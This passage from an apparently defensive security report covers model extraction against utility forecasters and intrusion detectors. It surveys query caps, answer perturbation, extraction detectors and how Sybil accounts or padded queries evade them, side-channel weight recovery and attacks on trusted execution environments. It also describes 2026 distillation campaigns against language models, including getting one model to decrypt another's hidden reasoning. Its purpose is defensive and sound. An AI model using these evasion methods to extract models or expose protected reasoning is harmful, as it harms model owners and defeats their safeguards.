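The last measurement is transfer, or how often attacks developed on the surrogate also work on the original. The owner prepares, say, 1,000 disguised intrusions that the surrogate classifies as normal, runs them through the offline copy of the real detector, and counts how many get past. The count is meaningful only if the disguised traffic still does what the intruder wants. Repeating the test with the baseline surrogate shows how much the queries helped. Chen and colleagues (2020) found that attacks prepared on their extracted copies succeeded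 significantly more often against the originals. Transfer can be high even when overall fidelity is modest, because the intruder needs only one disguise that works.

A test that finds no leak is less conclusive than one that finds a leak, because the owner may have used the wrong attack. TraintoDefend, a defence from 2025, trains neurons to have similar weights so that an attacker can't easily tell them apart. Its developers reported that existing attacks failed to extract their test models within 48 hours. Wu and colleagues then found that individual neurons could still be measured, and that the old attack was grouping measurements from different neurons together. With a better grouping rule, the attack recovered 100% of the protected layer's signatures in all six networks they tested, up from 0%. An owner who adds a defence should therefore rerun the test with an attack adapted to that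 defence.

The published numbers are a poor substitute for such a test. The neural-network attacks above mostly targeted classifiers of digits, clothes and other small pictures, and the controller experiments used simulated tasks such as the pendulum. None used a utility's load records, a plant's network traffic or a railway's sensor data. A load forecaster may have 20 inputs, compared with 784 for a digit classifier, which should make it easier to copy. But its inputs depend on one another and on the time of day, and an outsider may control only a few of them, which may make copying harder. An owner can't tell which effect is larger without testing the model itself.

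## Limiting and detecting extraction through queries

An operator should start with the defences against extraction that barely affect honest users: closing unneeded interfaces, identifying callers and capping their queries. Reducing or altering the model's answers makes it less useful to everyone, and inspecting queries for signs of theft produces false alarms.

### Interfaces, accounts and limits

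The example distributor's load forecaster accepts any temperature and any previous load that a caller sends. Most retailers don't need to choose these inputs. If they only want the forecast for the next two days, the distributor can publish it every hour as a file and close the query interface. A thief can then no longer change one input at a time and has to wait for the weather to change. The file can't answer what-if questions, such as how much demand would rise if tomorrow were two degrees hotter, so the distributor could keep an interface open for the few users who need to ask them.

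Each remaining caller should have a named account, so that the distributor knows whose access to cut off, and perhaps whom to sue, if a retailer's employee copies the model. Authentication doesn't prevent the copying, but it does make extra identities harder to get. A second account with the distributor requires a second electricity retailer or a stolen password, while anyone can open another account with a public web service in minutes.

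The distributor can then set a query cap just above honest use. Suppose a retailer's software fetches the next 48 hourly forecasts every hour, which makes 1,152 answers a day. A cap of 1,200 a day wouldn't affect it. A thief with one account would need 83 days to collect 100,000 answers and more than two years to collect a million. With ten accounts, 100,000 answers would take about eight days. No usable cap protects a very simple model, since three queries were enough to copy the linear forecaster. The distributor also has to decide in advance who may lift the cap in an emergency, when a control room may need far more forecasts than usual.

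The intrusion detector can't have a cap on its normal feed, because it has to score the traffic of every second.

### Returning less detail

Trimming the answers gives less protection than expected. *ES Attack* (2020) tested two kinds of trimming, rounding the probabilities and listing only the most likely classes, against a thief who trains a copy on synthetic inputs. When the target was a classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, the copy got 80.8% of pictures right with full probabilities, 80.3% with rounded ones, and 69.6% with only the most likely classes. On handwritten digits, the copy was more accurate with either kind of trimming than with no defence (96.7% and 95.4%, against 92.0%), so differences of a few points may be partly due to chance.

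Hiding probabilities entirely hinders an intruder more than a commercial thief. In *PRADA*, Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) compared copies of digit and traffic-sign classifiers trained on labels with copies trained on probabilities. Both kinds agreed with the original about equally often, but disguised inputs prepared on the label-trained copies fooled the original less often. An intruder wants a copy of the detector to prepare such inputs. However, analysts without access to the scores cannot tell an alarm that barely crossed the threshold from one that far exceeded it.

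### Altering the answers

Another defence deliberately returns slightly wrong answers. Suppose a detector calculates a 70% probability of attack and reports 55%. The label is still "attack", but a copy trained on the reported number learns the wrong confidence. More refined versions choose the error that most misdirects the copy's training, within a limit on how far the reported answer may differ from the calculated one.

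A thief can undo much of this by ignoring the probabilities and training only on the winning class. *D-ADD* (2025) points out that a defence that preserves the winning class then offers almost no protection. To mislead such a thief, the defence has to return wrong labels. Juuti and colleagues suggest giving a detected attacker the second or third most likely class. An intrusion detector has only two classes, so returning the second most likely one would mean reporting "no alarm" for a real attack.

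*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) nevertheless advises AI companies to "subtly alter responses" that their language models give to suspected thieves. If a company suspects the wrong customer, that customer gets a worse answer and may well notice. A controller, however, acts on its input without checking whether it is right.

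Suppose the distributor altered the voltage recommender's answers, so that the model calculated 11.0 kilovolts and the controller received 11.1. The voltage would rise, and a minute later the model would receive the higher voltage as an input. It would then recommend a correction, which the defence would also alter. Engineers who had tested the recommender only with its unaltered outputs could not be sure that this loop would settle. Even if it did, the needless adjustments would wear out equipment.

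Defences of this kind usually alter answers to queries that look unusual, so they would also interfere most during storms and equipment failures, when the recommender's inputs look most unusual. An operator who notices a strange set-point then can't tell whether the cause is the defence, a fault or an intruder. The decision record would also hold a number that the model never calculated, so the distributor would need to store both values and be able to explain the difference to a court.

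If the distributor suspects a caller of trying to extract the model, it should refuse openly, with an error that triggers the receiving software's fallback. It could still alter answers on an interface that only people use for what-if questions, but people base operating decisions on those answers too.

### Three ways to inspect queries

Juuti and colleagues proposed PRADA, a detector that analyses each client's queries separately. They assumed that an honest user's queries scatter naturally, while an extraction program changes its inputs in controlled steps and so repeatedly produces the same few distances between queries.

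1. For each new query, PRADA measures the distance to the nearest earlier query from the same client that the model put in the same class. To save memory, it compares against a selection of the earlier queries.
2. Once it has more than 100 distances, it drops any that lie more than three standard deviations from the average.
3. It applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which gives a number between 0 and 1. The number falls as the distances depart from a bell curve.
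4. If the number is below a threshold that the owner has set, PRADA raises an alarm.

On a digit classifier, the detector caught one well-known attack after 120 queries and another after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign classifier, the threshold that gave no false alarms missed an attack whose steps happened to resemble the distances between ordinary queries. A stricter threshold caught that attack after 440 queries, but it also set off many false alarms on series of photographs taken as a car approached a sign. Utility data look a lot like those series, because each second of network traffic resembles the one before it.

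An attacker can also pad the attack with useless queries that restore the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimated that this would take at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one. Some newer attacks don't need the padding. When *ES Attack* ran PRADA on 300,000 synthetic digit pictures, PRADA detected none of them.

*FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) instead uses values from inside the model. For each class, it first selects 20 to 100 training examples that the model classifies with high confidence. When a query arrives, it records the outputs of five layers of the network and measures their distance from the outputs for the selected examples. A small classifier, trained on the model's own training data and a collection of outside data, then uses these distances to score how likely the query is to be unlike the training data. A single score is unreliable, so FDINet averages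 the scores over a batch of, say, 50 queries from one client and raises an alarm if the average is too high.

With batches of 50, Yao and colleagues reported catching 80% to 100% of the attack batches while wrongly flagging at most 4.1% of honest ones. Some of these results probably overstate how well the method works, because in three of the four tasks the outside data came from the same collections that two of the six attacks used for their queries.

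FDINet can also look for clients who are working together. It compares the distances from two clients and treats the pair as colluding if a statistical test finds no significant difference between their averages. This worked more than 91% of the time in a simulation with 100 clients. The method would be risky for the distributor because its honest retailers all ask about the same region's weather. They would send very similar queries and could be mistaken for colluders.

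FlowGuard ignores who is asking. Schwarzer, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *FlowGuard*, designed it for intrusion detectors in energy systems, and it judges every query by how probable that query would be among legitimate ones. To estimate this, it uses a normalizing flow, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic data by moving each point along a smooth path. In training, the program pairs random noise points with real examples, draws a straight line between each pair, and teaches the network the direction of travel. The finished network can run in reverse, so FlowGuard takes a query back to the noise it would have come from and calculates

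log p(x) = log p₀(z) − S

Here x is the query, z is the noise point the flow maps x to, p₀ is the bell curve the noise is drawn from, and S measures how much the flow stretches space along the way. FlowGuard blocks the query if the result falls below a threshold set using legitimate data.

Suppose the only input is the previous day's load, which in honest queries follows a bell curve around 300 megawatts with a standard deviation of 20. The flow then only has to multiply the noise by 20 and add 300, and S is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3.0. A query with 310 megawatts maps back to 0.5 and scores −4.0, while a query with 400 maps back to 5 and scores −16.4. A threshold of −8 passes the first and blocks the second, but it would also block an honest query on the day after a record heatwave pushed the load to 400.

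FlowGuard exploits the fact that nothing in the design of MAZE and DisGUIDE, the synthetic-query attacks described earlier, makes their inputs resemble real data.

### What the comparison measured

Schwarzer and colleagues compared the three detectors on 200 attack queries and 200 clean ones. They sent the attack queries first from one identity and then from 100. Using many false identities in this way is called a Sybil attack.

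| | MAZE caught, 1 identity | MAZE caught, 100 identities | DisGUIDE caught, 1 identity | DisGUIDE caught, 100 identities | Clean queries flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRADA | 84% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 0% |
| FDINet | 54.5% | 50% | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| FlowGuard | 96.5% | 96.5% | 100% | 100% | 17% |

PRADA fell from 84% to 0% because the set-up spread 200 queries over 100 identities, or two each, and PRADA doesn't test a client until it has more than 100 distances. A real attack with a million queries would send 10,000 from each of 100 identities. That is enough for PRADA to test them, though it might still not detect the attack. To stay under 100 queries per identity, the attacker would need more than 10,000 identities. FlowGuard stayed at 96.5% because it doesn't use identity.

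When Schwarzer and colleagues tested FDINet against the MAZE attack, it did no better than guessing, flagging about half of the attack queries and 53% of the clean ones. Yao and colleagues reported a false positive rate of at most 4.1%. Part of the gap may be because Schwarzer and colleagues scored single queries, while Yao and colleagues scored batches.

A bigger weakness is that the paper is about intrusion detectors in energy systems, but the model it protects classifies CIFAR-10 pictures. Network traffic mixes counts, addresses and categories, so synthetic traffic may be easier or harder to detect than synthetic pictures. Schwarzer and colleagues ran each condition once. They didn't test an attacker who knows about FlowGuard and trains the query generator to score well on it, although they acknowledge that this could narrow the gap. They name data from electrical substations as a next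 step. Until someone tests FlowGuard on such data, the distributor has no good reason to expect 96.5% on its own network.

### False alarms at one query a second

The detector in the illustrative distributor receives 86,400 legitimate queries a day. If FlowGuard wrongly blocks 17% of them, that is 14,688 a day, or about one every six seconds. The 17% comes from only 200 clean pictures, so even on similar data the true number of wrongly blocked queries could plausibly be between 10,000 and 20,000 a day.

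FlowGuard sits in front of the detector, so each query it blocks is a second of traffic that the detector never examines. The distributor would lose about four hours of monitoring a day, and the lost seconds would be the ones with the strangest traffic, which an intrusion detector is meant to examine. On this feed, a filter should therefore flag the query and let it through.

Investigating every flag is also impractical. If a thief sent 200 queries in one day and FlowGuard flagged 193 of them, those 193 would make up only 1.3% of that day's flags.

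Counting flags per hour works better. At a false-flag rate of 17%, the distributor would expect about 612 false flags an hour, usually within about 45 of that number if the errors are independent. A thief who sent 200 queries in one hour would add about 193 flags, well outside that range. Ten queries an hour would be hard to distinguish from normal variation, but at that rate the thief would need more than 11 years to send a million. In practice, errors cluster because one unusual event affects many consecutive seconds, so the distributor would have to learn the normal variation from its own records.

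To get down to ten false flags a day, the detector would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 8,640 queries. A test on 200 clean queries is far too small to show this. Even if a detector raises no false alarms in 200 queries, as PRADA did, its true rate could still be about 1.5%, or nearly 1,300 false flags a day. Showing a rate of one in 8,640 with reasonable confidence takes about 26,000 clean queries without a flag. The detector receives that many in a little over seven hours, but the distributor should sample them across different seasons and operating conditions.

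### Queries that look honest

The statistical difference between a thief's queries and an honest user's limits how well any test can detect extraction by inspecting queries. If the two sets of queries are modelled as draws from two probability distributions, this difference can be measured by the total variation distance, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. No test's detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by more than this distance. Inspecting more queries can help because small differences can add up. But if the thief's whole sequence of queries has the same distribution as an honest user's, the distance is 0, and no test can flag the thief at a higher rate than it flags honest users, however many queries it inspects.

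Juuti and colleagues concede that an attacker who mimics ordinary queries can get around PRADA. This takes no skill with the load forecaster, because a retailer can train a surrogate on the answers to its ordinary queries. If it saves the 1,152 answers it receives each day, it has 420,480 examples after a year, more than four times the 100,000 in the distributor's extraction test. The only protections are the contract and perhaps marks that later reveal a copy's origin.

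A thief who sends only ordinary-looking queries learns less about the model, because few such queries concern storms and other rare conditions. Learning about those conditions requires unusual queries, which inspection can detect. FlowGuard and similar detectors are therefore more useful against a saboteur testing how a model behaves in rare conditions than against a competitor who wants cheap forecasts.

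### The 2026 campaigns against language models

The largest extraction campaigns reported so far targeted language models. AI companies call the technique distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Companies routinely distill their own models, and the dispute is about distilling someone else's without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of those exchanges. Resellers spread the traffic over many accounts and mixed it with unrelated customers' requests, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model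 within 24 hours.

Each request looked harmless on its own, but the company noticed variations on the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow ability. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests with coordinated timing.

The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of accused companies. The agencies alleged that Alibaba used answers from Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 to improve its own models' programming and customer-service skills, among other things. They recommended watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more use than one person could produce. They also reported that the companies switch routes automatically when blocked and check the quality of the answers they receive to detect countermeasures,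 which suggests that altered answers may not fool them for long.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charges the next day. According to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), it called them baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that US companies also use, including on Chinese models. The ministry also complained that US companies impose unfair geographic restrictions on their users, according to *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet.

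At the end of September, OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*. The campaign targeted protected reasoning, the working that a model writes out before answering and that OpenAI hides from users. OpenAI sends this reasoning to the user's software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the operators took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked a model in another to decrypt it. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for this. Moonshot had denied in July that its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

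Tom's Hardware also covered a September report in which Anthropic accused Moonshot of relaying customers' requests to Claude over ten days. The number of requests per account varied enormously.

| Reported activity | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three companies, reported by Anthropic in February | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Moonshot's relay, reported by Anthropic in September | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
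| July campaign, reported by OpenAI | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | About 4 |

A detector that waits for 100 queries from each account, as PRADA does, would never have tested a typical account in the July campaign. These figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the dispute, and Anthropic used its report to argue for export controls. The evidence that the extraction was coordinated is still stronger than the evidence of who ordered it. Outside researchers reproduced the encrypted-reasoning trick on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which confirms that the method worked but doesn't identify who used it in July.

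By November, OpenAI was acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). OpenAI checks individual requests, looks separately for coordinated campaigns, and acts against a whole network of accounts once it confirms a violation. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports that automated attempts to recover reasoning from an earlier prompt succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. The attackers in this test adapted to the defence, unlike those in the FlowGuard test, but OpenAI ran the test on its own models.

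### What a utility can borrow

The distributor should likewise compare activity across accounts. If several retailers' accounts send queries at matching times, or cover neighbouring inputs without overlapping, it should telephone those retailers even if each account looks normal alone. It should also share information, because if one supplier sells the same detector to ten utilities, a thief can send a tenth of the queries to each, and only the supplier or the utilities together could see the whole attack.

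The outside researchers gave a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in readable form. The distributor could leave a similar gap if it hid its detector's scores but forgot that last year's test version, which has nearly the same weights, still returns them to anyone on the internal network.

Query volume is a much weaker sign of extraction when the model is small. Copying useful abilities from a language model took hundreds of thousands or millions of exchanges, but a thief may be able to copy most of what makes a 20-input forecaster valuable with fewer answers than an honest retailer collects in a month. The content of queries is also less helpful, because a query with 21 degrees and 300 megawatts looks the same whether it comes from a scheduler or a thief, while a prompt that asks a language model to write out its hidden reasoning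 reveals what the caller wants.

The distributor has a great advantage because it knows its callers. Anthropic had to find 24,000 fraudulent accounts among a very large number of genuine ones, whereas a regional distributor may have only a few dozen accounts, which one employee could check in an afternoon.

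## Protecting models stored on field equipment

When a model is stored in a roadside cabinet, a thief can copy the file more easily than they could reconstruct the model through queries. The copy contains the exact weights, and the thief sends no queries, so limits and detectors on the query interface don't help.

### Copying the file

Suppose the illustrative distributor is considering running its intrusion detector in each of its 40 substations, on a gateway (a small industrial computer that links a site's equipment to the wider network). The model file would then be on 40 gateways, the installing engineers' laptops, the update server and backups. A thief needs only one of these copies. The file may also be only 100 kilobytes (100,000 weights at one byte each), which is smaller than a typical phone photo. A developer of large language models can watch for terabytes leaving its network,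 but the distributor has little hope of noticing 100 kilobytes.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, including stolen passwords, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and physical access. The report is about the most advanced commercial models, but many of these methods also apply to utilities. It advises developers to keep all copies on a few closely watched machines and let fewer people reach them. Putting a model in 40 cabinets does the opposite, so the protections on each copy matter more.

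Access control comes first, because most other protections do nothing against someone with a valid account. On a gateway, only the detector's software needs to read the model file. A technician can restart that software or check its version without permission to copy the file. The update server and the backups need the strictest control, since one login there may expose every model the distributor has.

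Encryption at rest means storing the model file in encrypted form and decrypting it only to run it. Someone who steals a disk, laptop or backup then cannot read the model, provided the key is not stored with it, for example in a configuration file on the same disk. Encryption at rest does not protect against an intruder who has taken over a running gateway, because the decrypted weights are in the gateway's memory.

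A security chip, such as a trusted platform module (TPM), is a safer place to store the key. It ties the key to one device, so a thief who removes the disk gets only encrypted data. If each gateway has its own key, the distributor can also cut off a stolen gateway from future updates without affecting the other 39.

A thief could still start the gateway from a USB stick and ask the security chip for the key. Secure boot prevents this by making each piece of start-up software check the signature on the next piece before running it. The security chip can also withhold the key if the software has changed. Neither check protects against flaws in correctly signed software.

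Signed updates extend the same protection to new software and new models. They stop an intruder from installing a program that copies the model off the gateway. Signing doesn't hide an update's contents, so the supplier should also encrypt the model inside it. The gateway must also refuse old versions, because they still have valid signatures and may contain flaws that the supplier has since fixed.

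Deleting a model from a retired gateway often leaves the model's data on the storage chip. If the model is stored encrypted, destroying the only key is quicker and more reliable. If the gateway no longer starts, the distributor should destroy the storage chip. These steps are easy to forget when a gateway is returned to the manufacturer under warranty.

### Guessing a weight from its power use

Even with all these protections, a gateway's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes as it multiplies inputs by weights. These variations can leak information, and are called a side channel.

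To exploit this leakage, an attacker needs a leakage model, a rule for predicting the signal from the numbers the chip stores. One common rule counts the 1s in a number's binary form. Another counts the bits that change when a new number overwrites the old one. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs one product at a time, and the chip stores each running sum, so every weight briefly affects the signal.

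Suppose the secret weight is 3 and the running sum starts at zero. The attacker feeds in four known inputs and records the device's power use for each one, a recording called a trace. The attacker then calculates how many 1s the stored product would contain in binary for each input and possible weight.

| Input | 1s if the weight is 2 | 1s if the weight is 3 | 1s if the weight is 5 | Measured power |
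| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5.1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7.0 |
| Correlation with the measurements | 0.39 | 1.00 | −0.04 | |

The predictions for 3 rise and fall with the measurements, so the attacker picks 3. But a guess of 6 would fit just as well, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* describes such near-ties for the first weight in each sum of 16-bit numbers. For later weights, the chip adds the product to an existing sum, which usually breaks the tie.

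The attack is feasible because the running sum lets the attacker guess the weights one at a time. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 possible values, which a computer can test quickly. If the attacker could see only the finished sum of nine products, they would have to guess all nine weights together, and the number of combinations would have 41 digits.

### What researchers have recovered

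Attacks of this kind usually require the attacker to know the model's architecture. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) showed in *TPUXtract* how to get it from a Google Edge TPU, a chip that runs neural networks in small devices. They removed the fan and heat sink and held an electromagnetic probe over the chip. They then identified the layers one at a time by running candidate layers on the device and finding the one whose signal matched the target's. They reported 99.91% accuracy in recovering settings such as the type and size of each layer, but did not recover the weights. The attacker must also be able to load models onto the device, which secure boot and signed updates should make difficult.

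In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues recovered weights from two small NVIDIA computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. They removed the heat sinks, cooled the chips with an external fan, and placed a probe between components on the circuit board. Using up to 20 million traces, they extracted weights from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier. On the Jetson Nano, the traces took ten days to collect and another day or two to align. Each weight then took about six minutes to recover. At that rate, a detector with 100,000 weights would take more than a year on one computer, although an attacker could divide the work among many.

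*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a faster attack on the parts of the Jetson Orin Nano that specialise in multiplying matrices. These parts apply one weight to several inputs at once, so the researchers added up the predicted signals of all these calculations instead of treating all but one as noise. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network, typically with 100,000 to 300,000 traces per weight. They chose the inputs so that only one weight at a time affected the result, which someone measuring signals from a live detector could not do.

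Horvath and Shumailov's team also put an antenna behind glass, a metre from a desktop graphics card running a small language model. They assumed the attacker already knew seven weights and wanted the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth among the candidates in tests on three parts of the model. The team doesn't consider this practical yet and notes that metal shielding would prevent it. A closed steel cabinet would therefore probably protect the distributor's gateway from an eavesdropper outside the fence, but not from someone who opens the door.

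Simpler chips leak more clearly. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered one exact 32-bit weight from an Arm Cortex-M4, a small microcontroller, with a 99% success rate after 171 traces. Before the attack, they recorded 50,000 practice traces on the same board, using weights they had set themselves. They attacked only the first of the network's 67 weights, which is the easiest to reach because the attacker directly controls its input.

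Side channels can also reveal the data a model is processing. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, held a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5 running a language model and identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words the model was producing. An attacker with a similar probe on the distributor's gateway might learn something about its network traffic even if the weights stayed secret.

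### Why a whole network is harder

None of these attacks recovered every layer of a trained network. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, published in November 2026, explains why recovering a whole network is much harder than recovering a few weights. The researchers simulated an attacker who sees the leakage model's output without noise. They judged a copy by whether it classified images as accurately as the original.

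Extracting an eight-layer network took 5,000 traces, and extracting VGG-11, a larger network with 11 layers, took 20,000. For ResNet-18, which has 21 layers to extract, 200,000 traces were not enough, and the computing alone cost more than $5,000. The number of traces needed grew exponentially with depth because values in deeper layers change less from one input to the next, and the attacker needs that variation to tell one guess from another.

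The copies made from 5,000 and 20,000 traces were approximate. Even 150,000 traces did not give the exact weights of the eight-layer network, mainly because of rounding. Suppose the running sum is 10 and the chip adds an input of 1 multiplied by a weight of 0.5. The next larger 16-bit weight is about 0.5005. But between 8 and 16, the chip can store only multiples of about 0.0078, so both weights give a sum of 10.5. If this happens for every input, no number of traces can distinguish the two weights.

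The same rounding makes an approximate copy useful, because an error that the attacker can't see in the signal often doesn't affect the copy's answer either. Other parts of the network also remove errors, such as a ReLU neuron, which outputs zero whether the copy calculates a total of −2.0 or −2.1.

Noise affects the number of traces needed much more than exactness does. Even a small amount raised that number about a hundredfold. At a noise level that matched the BarraCUDA results, 12.24 million traces recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights in a trained network, and 1.74% of the second's. BarraCUDA's own target had random weights rather than trained ones. At one query a second, a probe inside the distributor's cabinet would take 142 days to collect 12.24 million traces.

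This is reassuring for owners of deep networks that use 16-bit arithmetic, but less so for the distributor. Its detector may have only three or four layers, and models on field equipment often use 8-bit whole numbers, which avoid the rounding problem. *Kraken* attacked such weights. A partial theft can also be useful to an attacker. When the researchers kept the layers they had recovered and retrained the rest, they needed less data than training a copy from scratch would have required, and disguised inputs prepared on the copy fooled the original more often.

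An owner can reduce the leak without changing the hardware. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, trained several interchangeable versions of each layer and had the Edge TPU choose between them at random for every input. An attacker's guess that fits one version then fails on traces from another. For most of a network, this reduced the leak to below the usual threshold of a standard statistical test, and accuracy changed by less than 1%. Each extra version makes the model larger and slower. Passing that test suggests protection against simple correlation attacks, but *Kraken* shows that an attacker can combine several leaks in one trace. An owner should therefore also test the model against a stronger attack.

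### Running the model in a protected part of the processor

Encryption at rest does not protect a model's weights while the model runs. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is intended to protect them during that time. It is an area of the processor designed to keep code and data secret even from the machine's owner. A model is usually loaded into a TEE as follows.

1. The machine starts a protected virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own memory.
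2. The processor signs a statement about which software it has loaded. This is attestation, which can also serve as evidence of which model ran.
3. The model owner's key server checks the statement and sends the decryption key only if the software is what the owner expects.
4. The software decrypts the model inside the protected area. The processor encrypts whatever it writes to the memory chips and blocks other software on the machine from reading it.

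A graphics chip has its own memory, so a model moved there is no longer protected by the main processor. It stays secure only if the graphics chip also has a protected mode and the two chips can verify each other. NVIDIA offers such a mode for data-centre chips, but small accelerators in field equipment generally lack one. A small intrusion detector can avoid the problem by running on the main processor alone.

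Several attacks in 2025 and 2026 used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces two of them to the same weakness. In current server TEEs, the same data at the same memory address always produces the same encrypted value. If an address only ever holds "yes" or "no", an eavesdropper who knows what the program is doing can soon work out which encrypted value means which, without breaking the encryption.

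According to Intel, WireTap built a dictionary in this way for Intel's SGX, an older type of TEE. Battering RAM pointed two memory addresses to the same physical location, which let the attacker read and change protected memory. Both attacks worked on machines with DDR4 memory, and TEE.fail extended the eavesdropping to the newer DDR5. Its equipment cost less than $1,000 and extracted secret keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines, according to The Hacker News (2025). With the stolen keys, the researchers could also pass NVIDIA's checks while running AI workloads without any protection.

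Stealing an attestation key is especially serious because it can defeat step 3. An attacker can extract the key from a server in their own laboratory, use it to sign a false statement, and trick the model owner into sending the decryption key to an unprotected machine. Guarding the distributor's own servers does not prevent this, so the distributor's key server should accept only machines that the distributor has registered, not every machine with a genuine Intel or AMD key.

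*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits a different weakness. An interposer makes the memory ignore some of the processor's writes. The old data stay in place and still decrypt correctly, and the processor cannot tell that they are out of date. On Intel's TDX, the attack switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forged its attestation. The effect on AMD's SEV-SNP was more limited. The device costs under $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*, and takes minutes to install, but the attacker must also control the server's ordinary software.

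The suppliers consider these attacks outside the scope of what their products promise to stop. Intel (2025) kept to that position after TEE.fail, and AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* rules out a fix for the technique that Battering RAM uses. Intel also urged customers to protect the machines physically, as SecurityWeek reported. NVIDIA gave similar advice after BarraCUDA. According to *TEE Anchor*, a repair would require changes to the processor itself, and machines in tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. Substation cabinets lack that level of physical security, so TEEs give weaker protection to field equipment, which needs it most.

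Physical protections don't help if the attacker controls the machine's software. In 2026, researchers published several attacks on SEV-SNP that need no hardware access.

- StackWarp lets whoever controls the host run malicious code inside a protected virtual machine. AMD released fixes for most affected processors in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026).
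- Fabricked stops the processor from setting up the table that records who may use which memory. The host can then read everything and forge attestations, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* explains. AMD has issued firmware updates.
- XCA's *Mior* (2026) gets a similar result by sending the set-up data to a device that the attacker controls.
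- *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes extracting the secret from which one generation of AMD server chips derives its attestation keys.

A TEE still makes theft harder, because anyone with administrator rights would need an unpatched flaw or a hardware attack to copy the model from memory. Without a TEE, they could copy it with ordinary tools. These demonstrations used server processors, but many gateways have smaller chips with different TEEs, so the distributor should ask its supplier what those TEEs protect against and who has tested them.

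### Where to run the example detector

The example distributor can run its detector on ordinary substation gateways, inside TEEs in the substations, or in a guarded central control room.

| | Ordinary gateway | TEE in the substation | Control room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added delay | None | Very little | Perhaps 50 milliseconds |
| If the connection fails | Detection continues | Detection continues, but a restart may fail if the key comes from a central server | Detection stops until the connection returns |
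| Copies in the field | 40 | 40 | None |
| Who could take the model | Anyone who gains administrator rights or opens the cabinet and defeats its protections | Someone with a hardware attack or an unpatched flaw | An insider or an intruder in the control room |

An extra 50 milliseconds hardly matters here, because a person has to investigate each alarm. The case for local hardware would be stronger if the model had to open a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second.

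Losing the connection is a more serious objection, because an intruder may cut it on purpose. The gateway can store the summaries and send them later. Eight hours of two-kilobyte summaries take up about 58 megabytes. But analyzing them later won't stop an attack in progress. The distributor should therefore treat a lost connection as an alarm and leave a few fixed rules running on the gateway, such as a warning whenever an unknown device appears. These rules are common, so a thief would learn little from them.

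A detector is far less exposed in the control room than in the substations. If all 40 substations hold copies of the same detector, a thief who opens one cabinet could learn how to avoid detection at the other 39. The distributor should therefore run the detector centrally, on its own hardware if it can. If it rents a cloud server instead, a TEE and a machine not shared with other customers are both worth having. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) describes attacks in which one cloud customer learns about another's model by timing their shared use of a processor.

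A few remote substations may lose their connection so often that they need a local copy of the model. The distributor can put that copy in a TEE to keep out remote intruders and curious technicians, and can train it separately so that it reveals less about the central detector. If a gateway holding a local copy goes missing, the distributor should assume that the thief has the model and replace that model at every site that uses it.

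## Keeping operational data from leaking through training and sharing

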